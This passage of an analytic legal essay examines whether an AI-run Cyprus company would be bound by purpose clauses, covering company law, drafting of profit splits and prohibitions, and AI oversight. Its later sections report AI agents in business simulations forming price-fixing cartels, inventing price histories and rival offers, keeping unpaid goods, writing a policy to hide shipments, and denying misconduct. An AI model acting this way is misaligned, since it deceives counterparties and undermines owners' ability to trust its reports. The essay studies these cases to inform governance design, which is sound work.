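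A founder who followed Brensing's plan literally would therefore have a weaker clause than she probably intended. Section 33A of the Cypriot law contains both of the directive's rules. Its first subsection lets a company escape a contract outside its objects if it can prove that the other party knew this or could not have been unaware of it. Its second subsection prevents the company from using restrictions on its officers' powers in the articles or memorandum against third parties, even if it has published them. A weapons ban in the articles does not change the objects and is most naturally read as a restriction on the officers, which puts it under the second subsection. Even if the weapons maker had read the ban before signing, it could then hold the company to the contract.

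The company's other paperwork may make this worse. To save time, a founder might adopt the registrar's model memorandum for a company of "general objects", which would probably cover selling software to a weapons maker. However, the registrar describes these companies as limited to activities that need no licence from a regulator. If the sale required an export licence, the company could argue that the sale fell outside even the general objects, though it would still have to prove that the buyer knew this.

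The founder can avoid most of this by writing the limit into the objects and putting it in the memorandum. If the object were developing and selling software for civilian use, the weapons contract would fall outside it. A sentence forbidding the directors to accept weapons contracts would probably not have that effect, even in the memorandum, because it still restricts the officers. Objects in the memorandum are also harder to change, since a court has to confirm the alteration.

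A clause in the articles still has some legal effect in Cyprus. Under section 21, the registered memorandum and articles bind the company and its members as if each member had signed and sealed them. The holding company, as the only member, has therefore promised to observe the weapons ban, but the AI system and the weapons maker have made no such promise.

### The weapons contract

The table shows how these rules apply to the €400,000 contract, assuming that the AI system's signature counts as the company's and that the weapons maker has no other connection with the company.

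| Place of registration and position of the ban | Buyer did not know of the ban | Buyer knew of the ban | A member's power to stop the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, in the articles | Contract binds | Contract binds | Probably only before signature |
| Cyprus, as part of the objects in the memorandum | Contract binds | Company can escape if it proves what the buyer knew | Probably only before signature |
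| UK, in the articles | Contract binds | Contract binds unless there is further evidence of bad faith | Only before the company is legally committed |
| Delaware, in the charter | Contract binds | Contract binds, subject to the court's power to set it aside | Before signature, and sometimes afterwards |

The assumption about the signature is open to challenge. Section 33 of the Cypriot law lets "any person" acting under the company's authority make a contract for it, and section 33A protects outsiders against the acts of "officers", a term that includes directors, managers and secretaries. Software is neither a person nor an officer, so a company that regretted the deal might argue that nobody had made it. The weapons maker would reply that the holding company, as director, had made the contract through the system it put in charge. This reply should usually succeed, because the holding company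 let the same system sign every other contract and took the benefit of them. The founder could remove the doubt with a provision, described by Bayern and colleagues, that adopts the system's acts as the company's own. This would also make it harder for the company to disown the weapons contract.

The next difficulty is proving knowledge. In the one Cypriot case where knowledge helps, the company has to show what the weapons maker knew, and Brensing's public reports and published clauses would not be enough. The company could create better evidence by having the AI system send the objects to every customer and ask for an acknowledgement before signing. This costs almost nothing, and an honest customer has no reason to refuse. Its weakness is that the company relies on the same AI system to send the notice.

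A member's right to go to court in advance is worth little in this structure, because the holding company is the only member and can already veto the deal as director. Cypriot courts draw heavily on English company law, which would probably give another member, if there were one, the right to seek an order. According to Mondaq, which publishes guides by law firms, members of a Cypriot company can tell its directors how to manage the business only by altering the articles. The larger obstacle is time. A human board may negotiate a supply contract for weeks, which lets a worried shareholder find a lawyer, but an AI system can receive an offer and accept it within a minute. Delaware law suits an AI-directed company better than the UK rule because a court can undo a signed contract, but a stockholder has to ask for this and the judge has to think it fair to the buyer.

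Brensing's veto and monitoring software could fill this gap, but only if they work before a contract is signed. The company would have to hold back contracts with certain customers until a person had approved them. If the holding company were alerted only the following morning, the contract would already be binding.

### Which director is in breach

The AI system holds no office in the company and owes it no duty. The holding company is the only director, so any breach of duty is the holding company's. According to the guide on Mondaq, directors in Cyprus are personally liable for loss their ultra vires acts cause the company.

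How a court would describe the breach is uncertain. It might treat the system's signature as the holding company's own act as director. The holding company would then have acted against the articles, and its good intentions would hardly matter. Or the court might treat the system as equipment that the holding company failed to supervise. The dispute would then be about what instructions the holding company gave, whether it tested them and how quickly it reacted. If it had told the system to refuse defence customers and checked that it did, it would have a reasonable defence on the second view but a much weaker one on the first.

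Current guidance in Cyprus leans towards the second view. In the Cyprus chapter of Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), the lawyers Solomou, Ayiomamitis and colleagues write that no specific provision governs how boards oversee AI. Directors' general duties of care, skill and fiduciary responsibility apply, and these require them to understand and oversee material risks from the company's use of AI. Directors who fail to do so may face penalties and potentially personal liability. The guidance addresses companies where people run the business and use AI within it, so applying it to a director who has handed the whole business over to AI extends it beyond the cases it addresses.

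The woman who controls the holding company is harder to sue. In *HMRC v Holland* (2010), a man ran a company that was the director of 42 others. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that he was not himself a director of the 42 companies, because everything he did was within his role at the corporate director. The decision does not bind Cypriot courts, but they may well find it persuasive. If they followed it, she would owe her fiduciary duties to the holding company, and the operating company whose articles contain the weapons ban could not ordinarily sue her for ignoring it. A founder who wants her to be answerable could appoint her as a second director of the operating company.

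### Whether duties on insiders are enough

Defenders of purpose clauses can reply that none of this matters much, because the clause is aimed at the people inside the company. The Cohen Committee took this view of objects, and there are good reasons for it. A supplier should not lose its money because it failed to study its customer's constitution, and the directors are better placed than any outsider to know the limits and keep to them. Human directors can also face consequences for breaching their duty to keep within the clause. Bennett and Claassen point out that a purpose written into the charter can change the content of directors' duties and ultimately their liabilities. In *Re Samuel Sherman plc* (1991), an English court disqualified a director whose failings included overstepping the company's objects.

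All of this evidence comes from companies run by people. Since the threat of a lawsuit does not deter an AI system, the duty can influence it only through the holding company. A holding company with substantial assets or a reputation to protect has a reason to take care that the system follows the duty, but the threat of a claim means very little to a shell with €1,000 in the bank.

The reply is also stronger for some of Brensing's clauses than for others. The profit split, for example, mainly restrains the owner, so it needs to bind insiders. The holding company is an insider, and the protection for third parties was not written for it. If the money went to the holding company, the company would in principle have a claim against it.

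The weapons ban, by contrast, mainly protects people outside the company who might be harmed by the weapons, and a payment from director to company doesn't help them. Once the contract binds, the company must either deliver the software and break its own articles, or refuse and pay damages. If the weapons maker has to buy a replacement for €550,000, it can claim the extra €150,000 over the contract price, which is half of the €300,000 the company owns. A director who wanted to protect the company's money would be tempted to deliver.

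It is therefore worth giving prohibitions of this kind some effect on outsiders, and Cypriot law allows a limited effect if the founder drafts the ban as part of the objects. The usual objection, that outsiders cannot be expected to read the constitution of every company they deal with, was a good reason to protect the cab seller of 1945. It is less persuasive if the weapons maker also uses an AI system for its purchasing, since software can download and read a company's public documents in seconds. Publication alone would not prove knowledge. But if the buyer's records showed that its software had retrieved the memorandum and flagged the civilian-use object, the company would have a strong argument that the buyer could not have been unaware of it.

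## How precisely a purpose can be written

The weapons contract was an easy case in one respect, because it clearly broke the clause. With most purpose clauses, the parties would first argue about whether the company had broken the clause at all. The kind of provision the founder wrote largely determines how quickly an auditor or a judge could settle that argument.

### Four kinds of provision

A broad aim names a result the company should work towards, such as better public health. A prohibition names something the company may not do. A fixed allocation sets how much money must go to a stated use, and a procedural duty requires the company to take a particular step, such as publishing a report.

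| Kind | Example | Evidence of a breach | How a company could comply and still defeat the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | Have a positive impact on society | An assessment of the company's overall effect | Choose the measure on which it does best |
| Prohibition | No weapons work | One contract, delivery or payment | Sell to a dealer who supplies the weapons maker |
| Fixed allocation | Half of net profit for AI governance | The accounts and bank records | Reduce the profit before dividing it |
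| Procedural duty | A public report every quarter | A missed deadline or a missing item | Publish a report that tells readers nothing useful |

It is very hard to prove that a company has breached a broad aim. The British Academy's *Policy & Practice for Purposeful Business* (2021) quotes an example from the articles of Neighbourly, a small British company that connects corporate donors with community groups. Neighbourly is to promote its success for the benefit of its members and to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Anyone alleging a breach would have to weigh up the effects of everything the company does, and the company could set a benefit in one place against a harm in another.

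Procedural duties are much easier to check, but they can be just as easy to evade. Brensing would have the company document its "significant decisions". Unless the articles define the term, the company itself decides which decisions count. A founder could set a threshold of €50,000, but two contracts of €45,000 with the same customer would each fall below it. She could close that gap by adding together all contracts with one customer in a year, but this would mean more paperwork and still miss decisions that cost nothing, such as dropping a safety check.

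### Testing Brensing's prohibitions

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, mainly as a standard for states. It has some relevance to companies because, under its preamble, "every organ of society" should also promote the rights it lists. A company could plainly violate the articles on slavery or equal pay for equal work, but it could hardly violate the right to a nationality, because only states grant nationality.

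The difficult cases lie between these. Suppose the Cyprus company's AI system sells software that lets employers read their staff's messages. The Declaration protects people against "arbitrary" interference with their privacy, and the seller and an employee could argue at length about that word. Legislatures and courts have made it more precise through data protection law, which the company has to obey anyway.

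The Sustainable Development Goals are harder still to use. UN member states agreed on 17 goals in 2015, and progress on one can set back another. If the AI system rents cheap computing from a data centre that runs on coal power, the contract sets back the goal on climate action but supports the goals on economic growth and on industry and innovation. Nearly every business would be in breach if any harm to any goal counted as a contradiction, and almost none would be if only activity that opposed the goals as a whole counted. So although Brensing words this clause as a prohibition, it works like a broad aim.

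The ambiguity also affects the exit triggers, which include any prohibited activity. Under the strict reading, the holding company could find a reason to suspend the AI system at almost any time, while under the lenient reading the clause would give the system almost no guidance.

The OECD's AI principles fit a company better, since several of them address the organisations that develop and operate AI systems. But Brensing's explanation of how his company would meet them is partly circular. He says the purpose-binding satisfies the principle on inclusive growth and sustainable development, yet one of the duties in the purpose-binding is to comply with the OECD's principles. He treats the UNESCO recommendation similarly, offering the purpose constraints as proof of respect for human rights.

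A founder could replace the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals with a few specific rules, such as requiring the company to rent computing only from data centres that can document a stated share of renewable electricity. An auditor could check this from the supplier's certificates. The company might have to turn down its cheapest supplier, and the rule would do nothing about water pollution or poverty. Some coverage would be lost, but the original clause provided little of it in practice.

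Even Brensing's weapons ban is imprecise. It prohibits "involvement" in developing or deploying weapons, which clearly covers image recognition for a weapons maker but may not cover accounting software for the same customer. The founder could ban only software that the company knows its customer will use to design, build or operate weapons. This would allow the accounting contract, but it would give the company a reason not to ask customers how they will use its software. Or she could ban all sales to firms on a published list of arms manufacturers. Software can check a list in seconds, but the list would miss a new drone company and needlessly block the accounting contract. I expect most founders would prefer the list, with a duty to ask any customer not on it about its intended use.

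### The profit clause in numbers

Brensing does not define net profit, and the company has a good deal of influence over that figure. This makes even the fixed allocation of half the net profit, which looks like the most exact of his clauses, imprecise. Suppose the Cyprus company has revenue of €1,000,000 and costs of €600,000. The table excludes tax and shows the effect of booking €300,000 of extra computing as an expense, and then of paying the holding company a €100,000 management fee.

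| | Original year | With extra computing | With extra computing and the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Original costs | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Extra computing | – | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Fee to the holding company | – | – | €100,000 |
| Net profit | €400,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| For the stated purposes | €200,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| Kept by the company | €200,000 | €50,000 | €0 |

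In the last column the company has complied with the wording, because its profit is zero and so is half of it. Nobody need have lied, since the computing may be useful and the fee may pay for real supervision. But Brensing meant the company to pay for expanding its capabilities out of the half of the profit it keeps, and here it has paid for the expansion before dividing the profit. The owner, who was supposed to receive no profit, has received €100,000 as a fee.

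The amount the stated purposes receive also depends on whether the company rents or buys its computing. If it spent the same €300,000 on machines with a useful life of three years, it would normally book €100,000 of the cost each year. Profit before any fee would then be €300,000, and the stated purposes would receive €150,000 instead of €50,000.

One way to close the computing gap is to limit how much computing the company may deduct when it calculates the split, say to 20% of revenue. Suppose €150,000 of the original costs were for computing, and the company now spends €450,000 on it. It may deduct only €200,000, so its profit under the clause is €350,000 and it owes €175,000. Its actual profit is only €100,000, so it must take the other €75,000 from its reserves or expand more slowly. That pressure is appropriate if the company chose to expand, but if its supplier had raised prices, the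 cap would penalise the company for a cost it could not avoid.

To address the fee, the founder could require the company to add back to its profit every payment to the holding company or anyone connected with it. In the last column, this would restore €100,000 of profit and €50,000 for the stated purposes. The holding company would then have less reason to charge for supervision, but also less money to pay for it. A fixed allowance of €30,000 a year would help, although it might be too little in the year when the AI system needed the most supervision.

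Using a share of revenue avoids most arguments about costs. Twenty per cent of the original year's €1 million revenue would be the same €200,000, whatever the company spent on computing or fees. But if ordinary costs rose to €950,000 on the same revenue, the company would earn €50,000 and still owe €200,000. The holding company could also bill some customers itself, which would keep their payments out of the operating company's revenue.

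A combination would probably work better. The company could owe half of its net profit or 5% of its revenue, whichever is greater. The stated purposes would still receive €200,000 in the original year, and they would receive €50,000 even in the last column. But the company would have to pay even in years when it made no profit, which could put a struggling company out of business.

Two smaller gaps are easier to close. The company could argue that its payment to the stated purposes is an expense, which reduces the profit it has to share. On that reading, a payment of €133,333 would be enough, because it would equal half of the remaining net profit of €266,667. Brensing's rule that the company keeps the other half counts against this reading, and adding the words "before any payment under this clause" would rule it out with no drawback. He also says only that the money must be "allocated",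 so a company could put €200,000 in a reserve every year and never spend it, unless the articles set a deadline for paying it to recipients unconnected with the company. A deadline may force the company to fund a weak project because no better one has applied.

### Requiring every company to state a purpose

Brensing leaves it to founders to adopt a purpose. In 2019 a programme of the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, proposed as a principle that company law should require directors to state their companies' purposes and demonstrate commitment to them. The programme, called Future of the Corporation, holds that business should find profitable solutions to the problems of people and planet, and should not profit from creating such problems.

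The final report of 2021 is more cautious about the means. It formally proposes that company law emphasise directors' duties to determine and implement a purpose, and that governments publish guidance on how to put one into the articles. It lists a legal requirement to state the purpose in the articles as a "policy starting point", with possible wording from the Better Business Act, a draft law by the campaign group B Lab UK. The British Academy suggests model articles and better guidance on the existing law until Parliament acts. That law already lets a company pursue purposes other than its members' benefit, but few companies use the option.

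Critics could take this low take-up as a sign that the law is not what holds companies back. Colin Mayer, who led the programme, replies to this objection in *What is Wrong with Corporate Law* that critics overlook how purpose can address the gap between a corporation's private interests and those of society and the natural world. That may justify asking companies to state a purpose, but it does not ensure that they will write one precise enough to bind them. The company lawyer Paul Davies has warned that companies could exploit vague requirements to avoid any real commitment.

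J S Liptrap, a legal researcher at Quinnipiac University, defends the basic idea but criticises the examples. In *Corporate Purpose, Social Enterprise Law, and the Future of the Corporation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he argues that the programme mixes three ideas of purpose. Under its own definition, which he calls institutional, the company commits itself to a particular social or environmental problem and ranks that commitment above the interests of any group. The Better Business Act and the laws on US benefit corporations instead require directors to consider the interests of several groups. The third idea is the mission statement, and his example is the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose purpose is to "drive change to defeat serious chronic diseases".

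Directors who must weigh the interests of several groups can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group gained from it, so a breach is hard to prove. A mission statement names one goal but gives no test of success or failure, so Liptrap thinks it also leaves directors too much discretion. An institutional purpose can limit that discretion more if the company states it in detail. For a drug maker, that might mean naming the disease, the patients it intends to reach and the date by which it expects to reach them.

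Liptrap would have the state check this when a company registers. He borrows the idea from the regulator of community interest companies, a British form for social enterprises. That regulator also judges whether a proposed purpose benefits the community, but Liptrap would leave this out because he does not want officials deciding which purposes are worthy. They would reject a statement only if it lacked the required detail. He notes that the regulator reports little misconduct by directors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a regulator can only report the misconduct it finds, and all of the evidence concerns companies run by people.

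Such a check would catch some of the faults in Brensing's draft. A registrar could send back the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals and ask which activities the company means to avoid. The check would be less likely to catch the fault in the profit clause, which looks complete until someone works through the accounts.

### What royal charters specified

Detailed purposes were once normal. Kaja (2026), in *The Asking Price of Incorporation*, studied 260 of the 1,045 royal charters that the British Crown has granted since 1155. He concludes that early charters stated specific, enforceable purposes with a public side, while modern purpose clauses are broad and largely symbolic. His explanation is that incorporation used to be a scarce privilege, so the Crown could demand obligations in return and petitioners accepted them.

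The explanation is plausible, but Kaja's data support some parts of it better than others. His twelve variables include monopoly rights, revocation clauses and the length of each charter. None measures how specific the purpose is, so his finding about specificity rests more on his reading of the texts and on earlier historians. He also acknowledges that the older and more unusual charters are harder to find.

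The Massachusetts Bay Company's 1629 charter shows both the strength and the weakness of exact drafting. Kaja's *Refraiming Corporate Purpose* quotes a clause that required the company to give the Crown a fifth of all the gold and silver ore it found. This fixed allocation is better than Brensing's because it takes a share of the ore rather than of the profit from mining it. But the charter did not say where the company had to be based, and its governing body used the omission to move the charter and the company's government to New England, far from the Crown's supervision. The Crown revoked the charter in 1684 on the formal ground that the company had exceeded it, though politics clearly played a part.

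Modern purpose clauses, by contrast, are extremely broad. Kaja, in *Corporate Purpose and Commitment Issues*, quotes Walmart's, which permits any lawful act or activity that Delaware allows a corporation. The pharmacy chain CVS uses almost the same wording. Starbucks's clause mentions coffee bars, but only as one example of the business it may do. A registrar who accepts such clauses has no need to negotiate the purpose with the founder, so a founder who wants an AI-directed company to have a precise purpose has to volunteer it.

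### Discretion or loopholes

The case for a broad clause is that founders cannot foresee everything. Suppose the Cyprus company's AI system starts selling a service that floods public consultations with machine-written letters. This may be legal, and a list of banned industries would not cover it. If the articles also said the company exists to support open public debate, the holding company would have grounds to stop the service. A broad purpose may also motivate people. Kershaw and Schuster (2021), in *The Purposive Transformation of Corporate Law*, argue that an aspirational mission can tie employees and customers to a company and inspire innovation. That benefit is smaller in a company with hardly any employees.

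The drawback of a broad clause is that someone has to decide what it means each time it is applied. In an ordinary company the board does this, and its members have reputations to lose and can ask one another for advice. In an AI-directed company the AI system decides first, and it may make thousands of such decisions before a person reviews any of them. A founder who uses a broad clause is relying on the system to read it in good faith, and experiments are needed to find out whether it would.

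An exact clause relies less on good faith. The AI system can apply it without much interpretation, the holding company can check the result, and a court can see what the founder agreed to. But it has the same weakness as the profit calculation, because the more exactly the founder describes compliance, the more clearly she also shows what the company can do without breaching the clause. Each repair adds another definition, and with it another drawback in years she did not foresee.

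An aim can be precise without being a formula. Kaja's example is Tony's Chocolonely, a chocolate company whose stated goal is a cocoa industry entirely free of slavery. Anyone could recognise that result, so the company cannot easily claim success early. But it cannot achieve the result alone, and failing to do so would not prove that it had broken its commitment. So an aim like this still needs rules about what the company itself must do.

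For an AI-directed company, the exact rules should come first, because a person will often see a decision only after the system has made it. The founder can then add a sentence stating the aim and require the company to interpret the rules according to it. For the profit clause, that sentence could require the company to ignore any transaction whose main purpose is to reduce the amount it owes. The €100,000 fee would probably fail that test if the holding company did nothing to earn it, and the €300,000 of computing would probably pass if customers needed it. Someone still has to judge a transaction's main purpose. The AI system benefits from the computing and the holding company benefits from the fee, so neither is a good choice. The articles could give that decision to the outside auditor, whose own fee would come out of the same profit.

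## Whether an AI system in charge would follow the clause

An auditor judges a transaction after it has happened. Until then, the company keeps to its purpose only if the AI system does, and the articles do not bind the system, which is neither a member nor a director. Someone therefore has to turn the clause into something that affects the system's behaviour. The holding company can do this through instructions, training, limits on payments and contracts, and human approval of specified acts, though each of these can omit part of what the clause requires.

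### From the articles to the system's behaviour

A language model works from a system prompt, which its operator supplies, and from the documents and messages it receives. The woman who controls the Cyprus holding company could put the civilian-use object into the prompt. This takes little effort, and the system can apply the words to cases she never thought of. But she may paste in a summary that leaves out a definition, or forget to update the prompt when the articles change. The system also has to weigh the clause against its other instructions, which is a particular problem if one of them is to make as much money as possible.

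A system that runs for months can also forget a rule. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop named Andon Market. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna had no apparent reason to ignore the policy, so a rule can fail even when it doesn't conflict with the system's goals.

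In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do, which is reason enough not to rely on instructions alone.

Training changes the model so that it tends to behave a certain way without being reminded. This should make it harder for a customer to talk the system out of a rule. But a founder usually rents a model from a developer that has never seen her articles. If the developer allows it, she can pay for extra training on examples, such as offers from defence firms paired with the correct reply. The model may then learn the examples better than the rule, so it might refuse every message that mentions weapons but accept the same order when the buyer calls it "perimeter monitoring".

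Limits on payments and contracts do not depend on what the system has understood. A bank can refuse any payment above €10,000 or to a payee who is not on a list, and the company can keep its electronic signature in separate software. However, payment limits are based on amounts and names, not purposes, and a spending limit would not stop the weapons contract because it would bring money in. Controlling the signature helps more, but most contracts need no signature, and a promise in an e-mail may be enough to commit the company.

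Human approval works best for a short list of serious acts. At Andon Market, people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves. Andon Labs also formally employs all the staff, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone. However, people can only approve or refuse what they are shown. In the attendance case, the humans had to raise the matter because Luna had not.

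The list also has to stay short. If the Cyprus company signs 2,000 contracts a month and 5% of them need approval, at 15 minutes each, the approvals take 25 hours a month. If half of them need it, the approvals take 250 hours, and she will soon be approving contracts she has not read. It would be better for separate software to hold back every contract with a new customer, release those that pass both a check against the list of arms manufacturers and a question about intended use, and send her the rest. The AI system would then not decide which contracts she sees, although it could still describe a customer misleadingly.

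### What models do when the goal is profit

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, offers the most detailed evidence on how current models treat other people in business. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade or cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

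The prompt gives the model the primary goal of maximising profits and tells it that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". The simulation therefore shows how a model treats suppliers, rivals and customers when its owner wants only money and nobody is monitoring it. It does not test whether a model would follow a purpose clause.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, covers six solo runs of each model and four Arena games. None of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. The table compares them with three models that Anthropic released earlier in 2026. The findings on those earlier models come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* and from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

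| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Some, but less than earlier models | Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Invented a cheaper rival offer to push a supplier's price down |
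| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |

The four Anthropic models differ widely. Price-fixing declined in Opus 4.8, returned in Fable 5 and was absent from Opus 5.5, which deceived suppliers instead. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would have kept the same articles but been run by a less honest model. Developers replace their models every few months, so a founder whose current model follows her clause cannot assume that the next version will.

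GPT-6 Sol's conduct also shows a gap in payment limits, because keeping goods without paying for them involves no payment that a bank could block. Luna wrote itself a reasonable rule and then forgot it. Grok's written policy is a different problem because the policy itself was dishonest. A system that keeps its own notes can build up a second set of rules alongside the articles, and the holding company should read those rules.

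Whether dishonesty is profitable is less clear. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, and GPT-6 Sol, which kept the unpaid goods, averaged $14,428 and won three of the four Arena games. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and averaged only $9,235, behind Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and its predecessor Opus 5 at $11,182. The leaderboard lists margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 for its five highest scores, so the gap between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 may mean little. An owner choosing by balance alone would still have picked GPT-6 Sol over either of them.

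A model's stated commitment also does not predict its conduct well. In an earlier Arena test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Breaking a price-fixing deal is good for customers, but a founder should not rely heavily on a system's assurance that it will respect the articles.

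There are good reasons not to read too much into these results. Human buyers also bluff about rival offers, and a model may bargain harder with simulated suppliers that are themselves trying to cheat it. Most importantly, the models did what the prompt rewarded. This fits Armour and Eidenmüller's view that the choice of goal matters more than loyalty once an algorithm is in charge. It also suggests that a founder should make the purpose part of the system's goal, rather than tell the system to maximise profit and add the purpose clause further down as an exception.

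A direct test would put a purpose clause in the model's prompt and vary how much profit the company would give up by obeying it. For example, the clause could forbid selling sugary drinks from a vending machine the model runs, when those drinks would add $200 to the year's profit in some runs and $5,000 in others. If breaches rose with the money at stake, the founder would know that the clause had to be backed by hard limits. If breaches stayed rare, instructions might be enough for most clauses.

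### Real shops and real money

In businesses with real customers, a different problem has been that people talk the AI system into bad decisions. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts. Claude also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

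In the second phase, newer models with better tools ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder reported that manipulation by customers and legal obstacles remained problems. The weapons maker in the Cyprus example could therefore try to persuade the AI system that the holding company had already approved the sale, or that image recognition for a border fence is a civilian use. If the system believed either claim, it could break the clause without having a bad goal.

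A second AI system may not be much of a safeguard. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had one AI agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was ruined. That was one trial with models that are now old, but it is a reason to have a human approve the most serious acts.

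The 2026 trials are larger. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year shop lease, and told it to make a profit. Observer puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, nearly three times the starting budget. Stan reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. In Stockholm, Andon Labs handed a café's lease, budget and operations to an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy start, but covers only the first two weeks.

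In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. The page lists 15 businesses, including a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. They have made 12 sales, and all 15 have lost money, a total of $2,742. Under Brensing's profit clause, none of them would owe anything to AI governance. Continued losses would also give the holding company grounds to investigate under his exit triggers. A prohibition is most likely to matter when an AI system is in this position, because it then has a strong commercial reason to take any customer it can get.

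The owners in these trials asked for a working business, and no founder had bound the AI system to a social purpose in a company's articles. The trials show that systems forget rules, give in to customers and struggle to earn money. They provide much less evidence about whether a system would turn down a profitable contract because the articles forbid it.

### Designing AI systems to obey the law

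*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law whatever their owners want, with legal compliance ranking above their other objectives. People use computers to commit crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as fraud), and an AI agent that works at a computer as competently as a human expert could do the same for whoever gives it orders. The paper sees this as a severe risk to life, liberty and the rule of law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the proposal to government work and calls for proof that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before anyone entrusts them with public power.

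The proposal includes a new legal status. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls it legal actorship and examines its legal basis and technical limits. The agent would have legal duties and could be held to account for them, but it would not become a legal person with full rights. A legislature that accepted this status could close the gap described at the start of this section by giving the AI system itself a duty to act within the articles, though the duty would still need a consequence that affects how the software behaves.

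It is doubtful whether the argument extends to articles of association, which are private rules. The case for extending it depends partly on how law-following AI is defined. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first in an earlier series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the author describes the idea as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules" and says that AI need not follow every law. That description doesn't exclude a company's articles, so a founder could add them to the set for her own company.

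An AI system might also follow the clause indirectly, because it is designed not to help people break the law. In the UK, a director who uses an AI system to break the articles breaches the statutory duty to follow the company's constitution, so such a system might have to refuse. This works only if the designers include company law among the laws it must not help people break, and they may well leave it out in favour of laws against violence and fraud. The system would also need to know what the articles say and whether the members had approved an exception.

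The case against giving articles the force of law is that they differ from legislation. Public law applies to everyone, and courts have usually worked out what its main provisions mean, so a developer can train and test a model on it once for all customers. Articles differ from company to company and may be written by a single founder with odd or harmful aims. A model that treated every set of articles as law would obey bad ones as firmly as good ones.

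A model that ranks the articles above its owner's instructions could also refuse an order it should obey. Suppose the articles require the company to spend half its profit on the stated purposes by 31 December. The holding company suspects that the AI system is sending research money to a fraudulent recipient and orders it to stop all payments. The system could cite the clause and refuse. The safer ranking puts public law first, then any order to stop or suspend, then the articles, and then ordinary business instructions. The holding company could then halt anything, but could not tell the system to sell to a weapons maker. It could still remove the restriction from the prompt, so the ranking protects the clause better against careless instructions than against a determined owner.

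### How a human board compares

Watson (2021), a law professor at the University of Auckland, argues in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* that human boards don't have much conscience, in response to the common objection that AI directors have none. A company's conscience can only reside in its board, but directors do not bring their whole moral selves to the role. They owe duties to the company, feel pressure to increase its value, and share decisions with so many others that nobody feels responsible for the result. Watson concludes that replacing people with AI on the board would "neither improve nor worsen the potential for harm" in the corporate form.

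Her account of human boards is persuasive, but her conclusion goes too far. The law relies on penalties as well as conscience. A human director who ignores the company's objects may be disqualified, as the director in *Re Samuel Sherman* was, and one who commits a crime may go to prison. Neither threat deters an AI system. A human board also has several members, any one of whom may object, resign or call a lawyer. If one model makes all the decisions, it may repeat the same mistake in every contract without anyone objecting.

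An AI system has an advantage over a human director because the company can log every message the system sends and every payment it makes, whereas human directors usually leave only minutes and e-mails. The log is more useful than the system's own explanation of its actions, which may be unreliable.

The company can also test the system before giving it any authority. Watson reports that the legal scholar Florian Möslein expects the law to control algorithms beforehand instead of judging their behaviour afterwards, because "robo-directors" can be made to comply with specific rules. The vending results suggest this is optimistic for language models, but a founder can at least measure how often one complies. She could send the system 500 invented offers from weapons makers, some of them disguised, and count how many it accepts, which would be impractical with a human candidate.

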